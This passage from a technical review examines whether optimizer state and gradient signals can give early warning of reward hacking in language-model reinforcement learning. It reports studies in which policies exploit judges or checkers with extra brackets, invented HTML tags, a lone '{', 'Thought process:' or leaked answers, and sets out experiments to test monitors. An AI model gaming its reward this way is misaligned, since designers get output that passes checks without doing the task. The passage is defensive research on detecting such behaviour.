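Here the columns of $U$ are the $K$ strongest clean directions, and $\Lambda$ weights each direction by its relative strength. Any part of the gradient outside these directions is removed.

They compared this projection with ordinary reinforcement learning, gradient regularization (a penalty on large gradients) and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favours flat solutions. The table gives the true reward, measured on problems without the leak:

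| Method | Peak | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, $K=1$ | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, $K=5$ | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, $K=10$ | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The first three methods lost all their true reward by the end of the second epoch, while the projected runs kept almost all of theirs. With $K=1$, the training reward didn't reach the hacking level within 400 steps. With $K=5$ or 10, hacking didn't appear until about step 200.

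This suggests that the model needs to move in new directions to learn the hack. But projecting onto one to ten directions per matrix greatly restricts what a model can learn, whatever those directions are, and this restriction alone might explain the result. Projecting onto the same number of random directions would show whether the clean directions matter. The projection also benefited from clean training data, which ordinary reinforcement learning didn't use. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

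### Sharp rewards and growing gradients

Ackermann and colleagues studied the size of the gradient. They argue that hacks tend to be sharp maxima, starting from the premise that two answers with almost the same meaning should have similar true rewards. If the training reward scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one of them.

They turn this into a lower bound on the reward model's error. The error is the Bradley–Terry loss, which measures how badly a reward model predicts which of two answers people prefer. Its excess over the loss of the true reward is at least

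$$2\left(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\right)^2 P$$

where $P$ is the probability that two sampled answers lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ in training reward by more than $K$. The constant $L$ limits how fast the true reward can change with distance, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If $K=2$, $L\delta=0.5$ and 10% of pairs are this sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013. For comparison, a reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69.

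A separate step in the argument links a flat maximum in parameter space to fewer sharp pairs of answers. That step assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which suits a robot arm better than a language model. Text also has no obvious measure of distance. The theory therefore makes the link plausible for language models but does not prove it.

They then checked it by training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using a second, larger reward model in place of the true reward. To estimate sharpness, they perturbed the policy's weights in 32 random ways and recorded the largest fall in training reward. A penalty kept the policy close to an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model, which they periodically reset.

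After each reset, the gradient norm spiked while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the norm fell, along with the sharpness and the reward model's loss. The theory predicts that these three quantities move together, and they did, but the spikes followed the researchers' own resets, so the shared timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The gradient norm was also large when the reward was improving rapidly, which also happens when a model learns something useful.

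The clearest case of hacking involved grade-school mathematics. A 0.5-billion-parameter model wrote solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could see the correct answer scored them from 1 to 5. The smaller model learned to exploit the larger model's scoring by adding excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. Its true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed, and the gradient norm rose as the hacking began.

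This result comes closest to an optimizer-based alarm, because a lasting rise in the gradient norm should also raise $v$. But the rise coincided with hacking and didn't clearly precede it. Ackermann and colleagues weren't testing an alarm, so they set no threshold and counted no false positives.

### What happens when training penalizes large gradients

Gradient regularization gives some evidence about cause. It subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective, which steers training towards flatter regions. With the language-model judge, it raised true accuracy a great deal:

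| Model | No penalty | Penalty for leaving the reference model | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Part of the improvement may be unrelated to the judge, because regularization also raised the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2% when a fixed rule checked the answers instead. That gain is much smaller, so most of the benefit in the table probably came from reducing hacks.

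The method also yields a curvature reading at almost no extra cost. To find the slope of the penalty, the code moves the weights a tiny distance $r$ times the gradient $g$, computes a second gradient, and divides the difference by $r$:

$$\frac{\nabla L(\theta + r g) - \nabla L(\theta)}{r} \approx Hg$$

This Hessian-vector product is enough to calculate the curvature along the gradient. In one mathematics experiment, regularization lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating answers took 7.4 seconds. A run that already uses this method could log the curvature at every update.

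In the comparison by Deng, Huang and colleagues, regularization worked much less well on leaked answers, where it only delayed the collapse. They may not have found the best settings for it. Another possible explanation is that a copied answer is a flat maximum, where small changes to the text rarely affect the reward because the model earns full reward however it words the surrounding reasoning.

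Ackermann and colleagues warn that regularization could even encourage hacking if the training reward has flat but wrong maxima, and that monitoring the gradient norm could then mislead, though they hadn't seen such a case. If training with leaked answers is such a case, a low gradient norm is no evidence that the policy isn't hacking the reward.

### Hacks that work on many prompts

The number of prompts on which a hack works also affects its gradients. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in a model small enough to calculate exactly. The model, a transformer with 101,706 parameters, answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and its only possible responses were the 100 two-digit strings. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the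 number of accepted wrong answers fixed.

Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the model's accepted responses were wrong. After training with Adam, that rate fell to 2.5% when each of the 64 problems had its own wrong answer. When all 64 had the same wrong answer, the rate averaged 16.0% across ten runs, with a median of 11% and a range of 2% to 56%. Sharing a wrong answer made no difference when each problem had its own parameters.

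The explanation is that updates on one problem affect the others through the shared weights. A problem that accepts the wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it everywhere. A problem that rejects it has the opposite effect, because a rejected response has a negative advantage. In a simplified model where all problems are alike, the balance depends mainly on the sign of

$$u - \bar V$$

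where $u$ is the share of problems that accept the wrong answer and $\bar V$ is the policy's current success rate. If 75% of problems accept it and the policy succeeds half the time, training pushes the wrong answer up. Once the success rate passes 75%, training pushes it back down. The same hack can therefore grow early in a run and shrink later. Li, Pandey and Chen caution that their actual models violate the simplifying assumptions, so the formula doesn't predict where a run will end.

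The learning rate mattered as much as the checker. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, a learning rate of 0.001 raised the hacked share by an average of 3 percentage points. A rate of 0.003 raised it by 60 points, with increases in all ten runs. Even wrong answers that the checker accepted for only one problem became more common at the two highest learning rates, though less common at the three lowest.

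This experiment comes closest to showing a causal link between optimizer state and hacking, because a smaller $v$ also produces larger steps. However, it changed $\alpha$, which scales every parameter's step equally, while $v$ scales each one separately. The experiment also shows that large steps can make hacking more likely. That would make the effective learning rate a risk factor, but its value might not change at the onset of hacking.

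Testing $m$ and $v$ directly would be easy in this set-up. Saving both at all 400 training steps would take about 325 MB, and the researchers already calculate the hacked share exactly. But most of their runs used exact gradients with no sampling noise, so a warning sign that worked in those runs might disappear in ordinary training.

### Gradient norms and emergent misalignment

Related work looks for sudden changes during fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, tends to behave badly on unrelated questions too. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that this change was sharp and came with a spike in the gradient norm.

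In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same signs in a 14-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on harmful advice, then safe advice, then harmful advice again. To measure misalignment, they regularly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model rate the answers.

They found no clear spike in the gradient norm apart from jumps when they switched datasets and one spike near step 200, which they consider spurious. The norms they show come from a rank-32 adapter, while Turner and colleagues used rank 1, so this isn't an exact repeat of the earlier test.

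They used a rank-1 adapter to look for turns in the path of the weights. At each step, they compared the direction back to the weights five steps earlier with the direction forward to the weights five steps later. The cosine between these directions is −1 for a straight path and +1 for a complete reversal. The first phase again had a spike near step 200, but it didn't match the rise in misalignment. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model's behavior was getting better or worse.

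The dataset caused another misleading result. Its safe answers were much longer than its harmful ones, and the model appeared to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further harmful training. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

These results apply only in part to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning uses a fixed set of answers, so the researchers know exactly when the harmful examples arrive, whereas a hack affects the gradients only after the policy has tried it. Successive gradients are also much less consistent in GRPO than in fine-tuning, which makes a small change in their direction harder to detect. The behavior differs too, since a model can learn harmful advice from examples without exploiting a reward. It is still discouraging that no dependable signal was found, because fine-tuning should be the easier case.

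### What these results predict for $m$ and $v$

If the gradient norms behave as they did with the language-model judge, both averages should grow once hacking begins. If the norm doubles and stays there, and successive gradients are unrelated, the size of $m$ will have grown by about 91% after ten updates. Because the squared gradients quadruple, $v$ will have grown by about 120% with a decay rate of 0.95, but by only 3% with 0.999. The squared-gradient ratio would respond immediately. These changes would all appear after the first hacks, and clipping could hide the rise.

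For leaked answers, the GRIFT measurements give no consistent direction for the change in $v$. Squaring the ratio of the average norms on mathematics gives an 8% fall at step 5 and a 51% rise at step 10 if hacks replaced all honest answers. The direction of $m$ is more promising. While hacks earn above-average rewards, $m$ should point more towards the hacking cluster than the honest one, though this signal should fade once nearly every answer earns the reward. A monitor could test for it by computing $m$ for the same adapters and applying the same random projection, but it would first need the labelled clusters.

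The turn that Deng, Huang and colleagues measured should also change the direction of $m$, but a single reading of $m$ covers only about ten updates and is mostly noise. Summing the actual updates over longer periods would match their measurement better. If the new direction relies on different parameters, the distribution of $v$ across the network should change too. Even with a decay rate of 0.999, gradients from after step 20 make up 76% of the weight in $\hat v$ by step 80, because the run is still short.

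A hack that works on many prompts should make $m$ larger relative to $\sqrt{v}$, because those prompts push the weights in the same direction. If this push is steady and half as large as the noise, the signal-to-noise reading in the affected parameters rises from 0.053, its level under pure noise, to 0.24. A hack that works on only a few prompts would have little effect on the reading.

Fine-tuning results suggest that $v$ could fall instead. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that the broadly misaligned solution had a lower loss than one confined to the training topic, and withstood perturbations better. If an unwanted goal in reinforcement learning were similarly stable, gradients might shrink as the policy settled into it, which would lower $v$.

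## Harmless causes of the same signals

Many ordinary events in training change the gradients, and therefore the readings that an optimizer-based alarm would use. These events are harmless only in the sense that the policy's goal stays the same, and a few can make a training run fail.

### New batches move the target

Each new batch of attempts comes from a changed policy, so gradients can grow abruptly even when the goal stays the same. The formula that Ellis and colleagues derived for Adam's update after such a jump becomes simpler when the jump is very large. After $n$ updates at the new gradient size, the update approaches this multiple of its normal size:

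$$\frac{1-\beta_1^{n}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{n}}}$$

At the default decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, it starts at 3.2 times its normal size and peaks at 6.6 times on the twelfth update. With $\beta_2$ at 0.95, $v$ adjusts faster and the overshoot nearly disappears:

| Growth in gradients | $\beta_2$ | First update | Largest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 times | 0.999 | 1.03 | 1.27, around update 40 |
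| 10 times | 0.999 | 1.8 | 5.2, at update 17 |
| Very large | 0.999 | 3.2 | 6.6, at update 12 |
| 1.29 times | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.06, at update 12 |
| 10 times | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.11, at update 18 |
| Very large | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.10, at update 20 |

The smallest growth in the table, about 29%, is the realistic one. Ellis and colleagues measured it in PPO agents playing Craftax-Classic, a survival game. The gradient norm rose by that much just after each new batch of attempts, then fell below its starting level before the next batch arrived. A 29% rise takes the squared-gradient ratio to about 1.3, well below the threshold of 2.3 that Wortsman and colleagues used for loss spikes.

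A monitor can remove this sawtooth by comparing each update only with updates at the same position in earlier batches. An objective shift should still be visible afterward because it lasts from one batch to the next.

### Whether old averages contaminate learning

The cosine between the new gradient and $m$ also changes when the training targets change. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, studied Rainbow, an Atari-playing agent that learns to predict future reward. Rainbow computes its training targets from a frozen copy of its network, which it replaces every 8,000 updates by default. Across 12 games, the cosine averaged 0.389 just before a replacement and −0.002 just after it, although the agent's goal had not changed.

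Asadi and colleagues concluded that old gradients contaminate the averages and that the agent wastes updates undoing their effect. Resetting $m$ and $v$ at every replacement improved Rainbow's scores, both on those games and on a full set of 55. Most of the benefit came from resetting $v$, while resetting $m$ alone did little. Resetting at random times, but equally often on average, also helped somewhat, so clearing old gradients at each replacement can't explain the whole improvement.

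Ellis and colleagues reached a different conclusion by keeping both averages and resetting only Adam's step counter, which controls the bias correction. With unchanged gradients, this cuts the first update to 0.32 of its normal size. They tested it on DQN, a simpler relative of Rainbow, where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%. Resetting the counter gave 65.7%, ordinary Adam 28.8% and a full reset 23.5%. The large gain from keeping the old averages suggests that they weren't mostly harmful. Full resets also did far worse than ordinary Adam for PPO on Craftax-Classic.

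The disagreement is partly about the baseline. When Ellis and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 12 games, their full-reset agent scored roughly what Asadi and colleagues had reported, but their ordinary Adam agent scored much better than the one in the earlier study. They also used different game settings and trained for a third as long. *Adapt or Forget* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why either side could be right in some setting. Discarding old gradients removes the bias they cause but brings back noise. In the paper's bound on how well Adam tracks a drifting objective, the bias grows with $\beta_1$, while the noise term shrinks as $\beta_1$ approaches 1.

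Neither result depends on goals, so a monitor should ignore falls in the cosine that coincide with a replacement of the target network. GRPO has no target network, and *Do We Need Adam?* measured a near-zero cosine in GRPO, so the cosine has little room to fall. A rise is more interesting, but it also has harmless causes.

### Stale attempts and training collapse

Large training runs often generate attempts with a slightly old copy of the policy, so that generation and training can run at the same time. *GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics with GRPO. With fresh attempts, the cosine between successive gradients stayed near zero. When the attempts came from a policy 8 updates old, the cosine spiked around step 180, and reward and accuracy collapsed around step 220. With a lag of 16 updates, the cosine rose by step 80,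 and reward and accuracy collapsed around step 150.

That is a lead time of 40 to 70 steps, but for a breakdown in training rather than a change of goal. The cosine between a new gradient and $m$ would probably react more strongly than the measured cosine, because $m$ averages out some of the noise. If successive gradients share a constant component and have a cosine of 0.1, the cosine between a new gradient and $m$ is about 0.26.

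Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) got less warning in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They varied the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes of the old copy. In Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, training stayed stable when the product of the two was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Near that boundary, the cosine first settled as it does in a healthy run and rose again only around when the reward dropped.

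Collapse came after 32 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$, so the learning rate times the number of updates was $3.2\times10^{-5}$ in both cases. The match is less exact than it looks, because a collapse could be dated only to a refresh, and some runs refreshed every 32 updates. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lasted twice as long at the same learning rates. Still, an engineer can use a few trial runs to estimate when a given configuration will fail, without checking Adam's state.

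An unstable run can look a lot like one that has found a hack before it collapses, with the reward climbing and the cosine high. The reward eventually distinguishes them, since it falls in a collapse and stays up after a successful hack, but by then the warning is no longer useful. A faster check is to resume from a recent checkpoint and use fresh attempts for every update. If the cosine drops back towards zero, stale attempts probably caused the rise.

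### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates this numerical error from staleness by having the trainer rescore each token using the sampler's old weights.

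Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50, while the trainer gives it 0.52 with the same old weights and 0.65 with the current ones. The total gap in log-probability is 0.262, of which 0.039 is numerical error and 0.223 comes from the change in the policy.

In the 40-step runs, the numerical part of the error stayed roughly constant while the part due to staleness grew. A constant error biases every update by about the same amount, so it affects a monitor's baseline more than it affects changes from that baseline. It can still reduce accuracy. A 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 46.5% accuracy on an arithmetic game with a matched sampler, but without correction it reached 26.4% with a low-precision sampler and 0.2% with a stale one.

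In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the numerical mismatch as growing over training runs of hundreds of steps. Their measure adds up log-probabilities over a whole response before comparing the two engines, so longer responses can raise it even if the error per token stays the same. They also found that cutting the learning rate tenfold suppressed the mismatch, which a fixed rounding error wouldn't explain.

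The usual correction reweights each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, which can itself create a false signal. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, examined mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different parts of the network. A few tokens then get enormous weights. In one trained model, the bound on the gradient's squared error was more than twenty times higher with the exact correction than with none. If the gradient norm jumps, recomputing it on the same batch with the weights capped or removed can help show whether the correction caused the jump.

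### Longer responses

Zhang and colleagues also recorded changes that could easily set off an alarm. In 4- and 8-billion-parameter models learning mathematics, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. In the 4-billion-parameter run, the gradient norm also rose, and validation accuracy collapsed around step 300. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of response length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold, though the actual error may grow much less.

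Response length also directly affects the gradient norm. If token gradients are unrelated, tripling a response's length shrinks its gradient norm to 58% of its former size when the loss averages over tokens, and increases it by 73% when the loss sums over them. Measuring the norm on responses of similar length removes this effect.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rising norm to noise, arguing that the useful gradient should shrink as the model fits its data. A monitor can test that explanation by splitting a batch in half, with different questions in each half, and taking the dot product of the two gradients. The dot product should rise if a new trick is pushing many responses the same way, but not if the growth is only noise. A new legitimate habit would also raise it, so the test can rule out noise as the only cause but can't distinguish a trick from a legitimate habit.

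### Changes to tasks, rewards and settings

The figures in this part and the next come from the gradient and update formulas, not from training runs.

A change in the mix of tasks can alter both the size and direction of the gradient. Suppose two tasks push the weights in perpendicular directions, with average gradients of length 1 and 3. Raising the second task's share from 10% to 50% increases the length of the combined gradient from 0.95 to 1.58 and turns it by 53 degrees. This happens to be the average turn that Deng, Huang and colleagues found in the accumulated weight changes of a hacking run. A change in question difficulty can also affect the gradient, because GRPO gradients depend on each question's success rate. In both cases, $m$ follows the gradient within about ten updates.

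To check whether a change in the training prompts caused the signal, the monitor can generate fresh attempts at a fixed set of prompts at each checkpoint and compute the gradient from those. If the reading changes in training but not on the fixed set, the cause is probably the training prompts rather than a change in the policy.

Multiplying every reward by ten has no effect under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without normalization, every gradient grows tenfold, the cosine stays the same, and the updates change as shown in the tenfold rows of the table above. Equal growth in every layer is good evidence of rescaling, and dividing the gradients by the known factor removes that growth. Rescaling does change what training optimizes when a run has a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the larger rewards outweigh the penalty.

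Gradient clipping can make a layer look as if it has stopped learning when it hasn't. Suppose two layers each have a gradient norm of 0.6, and the limit on the whole network's gradient norm is 1. If one layer's norm grows to 6, clipping multiplies every gradient by 0.166, and the other layer's recorded norm falls from 0.6 to 0.1. Its $v$ then declines even though its raw gradients haven't changed. Logging the clipping factor reveals this immediately.

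Learning-rate schedules are simple to correct for. Halving the learning rate immediately halves the effective learning rates and the update size, while $m$ and $v$ don't change at first. Dividing the halved quantities by the learning rate cancels the change, though curvature may still drift afterwards. Correction is harder when a learning-rate cut coincides with a change in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues propose a schedule that times its first cut by the surge in response length, and in their runs this came at steps 204 and 160. With such a schedule, a drop in the learning rate is a sign that the policy's behaviour has changed.

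### Falling entropy and loss of plasticity

A policy's entropy usually falls during training as its choices become more predictable. If a choice between two tokens has no effect on the reward and the policy picks one with probability $p$, the average squared gradient with respect to the difference between their scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product drops from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, which would eventually raise the effective learning rate fivefold. If the drop were sudden, the effective learning rate would take about 1,500 updates to double at a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, or 30 at 0.95.

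A monitor can log entropy, but correcting for it is risky. Entropy also falls when a policy settles on one hack for every question, so removing the effect of entropy could remove part of the evidence. It is safer to compare the run with clean runs at the same entropy.

Loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn new things, can also shrink gradients. Some units may stop responding to any input, and the weights leading into these dead units get no gradient, so each update multiplies their $v$ by $\beta_2$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the effective learning rates of these weights double every 1,386 updates until $\epsilon$ limits the growth. If a dead unit becomes active again, the squared-gradient ratio jumps.

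Ellis and colleagues cite work by Lyle and colleagues in which lowering $\beta_2$ stopped the share of dead units from growing. To check for a loss of learning ability, researchers can count the units that stay inactive on a fixed set of inputs. They can also train a copy of the network on an unfamiliar task and see whether it learns more slowly than an earlier checkpoint did. A policy's objective can shift without any loss of learning ability.

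### Restarts that lose optimizer state

When a long run crashes and resumes from a checkpoint, part of Adam's state is sometimes lost, and the effect depends on which part. If gradients are unrelated from one step to the next, a typical parameter normally moves by about 0.23 times the learning rate at each update.

| Lost in the restart | First update, in learning rates | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
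| $m$, $v$ and the step counter | 1 | Close to normal within about 30 updates |
| $m$ and $v$ only | 3.2 | Still 41% too large after 693 updates |
| The step counter only | About 0.07 | Returns to normal as the bias correction fades |

The second case is the most dangerous because Adam uses two averages built from very few gradients as if they were complete. These numbers assume $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

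The weights are the same before and after the restart, so the policy's behaviour and raw gradient norm shouldn't jump at that step. If only the readings built from $m$ and $v$ jump, the checkpoint probably caused it. The monitor can confirm this by comparing the restored averages with the last ones it logged, then suppress its alarms until the averages have built up again. Oversized steps may still damage the policy during that time, so someone should also test its behaviour.

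### Why skill learning is the hardest to rule out

Engineers can measure most of these causes outside the policy. They know when they changed the learning rate, the rewards or the prompts, and they can refresh the sampler or reload a checkpoint to see whether the signal disappears. They can only partly correct for response length and entropy, because a reward hack can change those too.

The effect of learning a legitimate skill can't be subtracted in the same way. When a policy discovers a better way to solve problems, its success rate rises, its gradients can grow and its updates can change direction. Song and colleagues found that even stable runs could show a high cosine early on, while the reward was rising, before the cosine settled near zero. To the optimizer, a hack is another skill that earns reward. Moya and colleagues proved that when a checker accepts both a hack and a legitimate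 skill, the two can leave identical training records.

Holding the speed of learning constant would help with the cruder differences, since a sudden jump in reward produces larger readings than a gradual rise. But researchers would still need a true reward, a swapped hint or a situation where the two goals call for different actions to tell whether the new behaviour is what the designers wanted.

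| Cause | Readings affected | Distinguishing check |
|---|---|---|
| New batch or target network | Gradient norm rises briefly; cosine may fall to zero | Compare updates at the same position in earlier cycles |
| Stale attempts | Cosine rises, sometimes tens of steps before a collapse | Resume from a checkpoint with fresh attempts |
| Sampler–trainer mismatch | Steady bias; norm can jump if correction weights are large | Rescore tokens at the sampler's weights; cap the correction |
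| Longer responses | Norm rises or falls, depending on the loss | Compare responses of similar length |
| Task mix or difficulty | $m$ changes size and direction within about ten updates | Recompute on fixed prompts |
| Reward scaling | Gradients in all layers change by one factor at once | Divide by the known factor |
| Gradient clipping | $v$ falls in layers whose raw gradients haven't changed | Use unclipped gradients |
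| Learning-rate schedule | Update size and effective learning rate change at once | Divide by the learning rate |
| Falling entropy | $v$ falls over tens to thousands of updates | Compare with clean runs at the same entropy |
| Loss of plasticity | $v$ decays for weights into dead units | Count dead units; test learning on a new task |
| Lost optimizer state | Update size jumps or drops at a restart | Compare restored averages with the log |
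| Legitimate skill | Norm, cosine and update direction can all change | Test behaviour or measure the true reward |

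## Testing a monitor against matched runs

A single run that starts reward hacking can't show whether an optimizer reading responds to the change of goal, because reward, response length and entropy often change at about the same time. Testing this requires groups of runs that go through similar changes, where only some end in a change of goal. No one appears to have run this experiment on $m$ or $v$, but *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides many of the components it needs.

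### Four kinds of run

The experiment has four groups of runs, or arms, that all use the same base model, number of steps and prompt difficulty.

| Arm | What the policy occasionally tries | Does it earn reward? | What an alarm would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded loophole | A trick | Yes | A correct warning, if it comes before onset |
| Unrewarded loophole | The same trick | No | The monitor reacts to the trick's presence |
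| No loophole | Ordinary solutions only | When correct | The monitor reacts to normal training |
| Harmless new skill | A useful method | Yes | The monitor reacts to any rapid gain in reward |

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems, using other language models as judges. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Only 19 of the base model's 174,760 responses used any of the 14 such tricks studied, and in three control runs the model took up none of them within 300 steps. So the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with each trick replacing between 0.3% and 4% of them. After that, the model began hacking in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems but in none of 12 runs on easy problems. An experiment with easier problems in its no-loophole arm therefore could not separate the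 effect of the loophole from the effect of difficulty.

In four more runs, a rule rejected one trick that the judge would otherwise have accepted. Extending the rule to every trick would produce the unrewarded runs, with the same starting weights and prompts as the rewarded ones.

The harmless skill must raise reward as fast as the hack does. Lyu and colleagues' "exposure" helps set this up. It is the number of rewarded tricks expected per step at the start of training, calculated by multiplying the batch size by the share of responses that use the trick and the share of those that the judge accepts. Onset came roughly twice as early when exposure was twice as high. If 2% of 256 responses use a hack and the judge accepts 60% of them, exposure is 3.1. A harmless skill that the checker always accepts would need to appear in 1.2% of responses to match. Equal exposure only matches the starting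 points, so before looking at any optimizer reading, the researchers should also compare the reward curves and adjust the starting share if they differ.

The experiment needs several hacks and several skills, with some kept back for the final test. By Moya and colleagues' theorem, the same run could belong in the last arm instead of the first if the designers had wanted the trick, so the experiment can only show whether hacks tend to produce different readings from skills.

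Leaving out the arms without a shift would make a monitor look better than it is. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations in constant conditions, where any collapse happened by chance. They selected 266 that collapsed and examined the period just before. Two standard warning signs, rising variance and rising autocorrelation, were more common in that period than in the simulations as a whole. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signs but never undergo the transition those signs are meant to predict. Research on reward hacking has the same gap. Wang, Hao and colleagues did train models without the added bonus, but their main comparison of detectors covers six runs that all hacked, so it can't give a false-alarm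 rate.

### Seeds, optimizers and a rule fixed in advance

Each arm needs many repeats with different random seeds. When Deng and colleagues used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, the average error was about 24%.

Testing whether a signal comes from the policy or from AdamW requires runs with at least two optimizers. *Do We Need Adam?* compares four that suit this test: AdamW, RMSProp (which keeps $v$ but not $m$), SGD with momentum (which keeps a running total like $m$ but no $v$), and plain SGD. On an 8-billion-parameter model with the longer response limit, their average scores on mathematics and science tests ranged only from 67.3 to 71.1. The monitor can compute $m$ and $v$ in all four cases, even when the optimizer doesn't use them. If an alarm works under AdamW but fails under SGD, it probably depends on the steps AdamW takes. Such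 a monitor would be of little use for a run like the one in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which used Muon with momentum set to zero and so stored no running average for the weight matrices.

Before the test runs begin, the researchers should write down the reading, the alarm threshold and the onset rule. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* explains that each time a developer adjusts a detector after looking at a test score, some information about the test data enters the detector, even if the software has no access to that data. The article recommends isolating the test data from the beginning or registering a replication in advance. Lyu and colleagues did something similar for ten later runs by recording which trick they predicted would take hold first and when. They were right about the trick in nine runs, and all nine onsets fell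 within the predicted windows.

The detector must also work without information about how the run ends. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) sets its checkpoints by absolute count, because "halfway through the run" depends on a length that is unknown until the run ends. Engineers may stop a hacking run early, so its length can reveal that it was hacking. Runs that end early also drop out of later comparisons, which can make a detector seem to improve over time when only the mix of runs has changed. Scoring the same set of runs at each step avoids this.

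### Measuring the alarm

Lead time means little if every alarm before the shift counts as a successful warning, since a monitor that raises an alarm at step 1 would always be first. The researchers should set a window, such as the 100 steps before onset, and count any earlier alarm as false. They should report missed shifts separately, because an average lead time over successful warnings leaves them out.

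Researchers also need to know how often an alarm would fall in the warning window by chance. *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning* estimates this by moving each seizure to a random time in the seizure-free periods and scoring the same alarms again. The equivalent for training runs is to move the onset of each goal change to a random time. If the monitor scores just as well with the random onsets, its lead times are not evidence that it can predict goal changes.

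False alarms are easiest to understand as a rate per run. For example, six alarms in 20 normal runs of 300 steps each is 0.3 per run, or one per 1,000 steps. After each alarm, the monitor should raise no more alarms for a fixed period, so that one long disturbance isn't counted repeatedly.

Earlier warnings usually bring more false alarms. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports warnings up to 16 days ahead with a loose threshold, but more than half of those alarms were false positives. A threshold twice as strict cut false positives to about 10% and caught up to 65% of the real cases. A reported lead time should therefore come with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

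The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a threshold. Each run gets a single score, such as its highest reading. Suppose three hacking runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal runs score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If each hacking run is paired with each normal run, the hacking run scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. To measure early warning rather than late detection, the scores must use only readings from before onset. If a hacking run's onset is at step 120 and its score uses readings up to step 100, the scores of its matched normal runs should also use readings only up to step 100.

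The last measure is how much the monitor improves on a baseline that uses only reward, entropy, response length and gradient norm. This baseline may be hard to beat. According to the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy, the spread of rewards, gradient norm and similar signals give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks down. An optimizer reading that gave 20 steps' warning of the same failures would add nothing to the baseline.

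Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, show how to measure what internal readings add to a prediction. They trained predictors on 23,788 short image-classification runs, first with loss and accuracy curves alone and then with readings of gradient noise and weight growth added. The extra readings improved predictions in all six combinations of network and dataset, but the gain ranged from negligible to substantial. The results are encouraging for internal readings in general, but the predicted outcomes were final accuracy and failed training, so they don't show whether such readings can warn of a changing goal.

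Exposure predicted which tricks took hold slightly better than the judge's error rate alone, with an AUROC of 0.974 compared with 0.937. Lyu and colleagues resampled whole runs to get a 95% interval for the difference, which was 0.020 to 0.055 and so excluded zero. Resampling single checkpoints would have made the interval narrower than the evidence justified.

### Why each run must stay in one piece

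A detector that learns from examples needs separate training and test data. Pooling the checkpoints from all runs and splitting them at random lets the detector succeed by recognizing the run.

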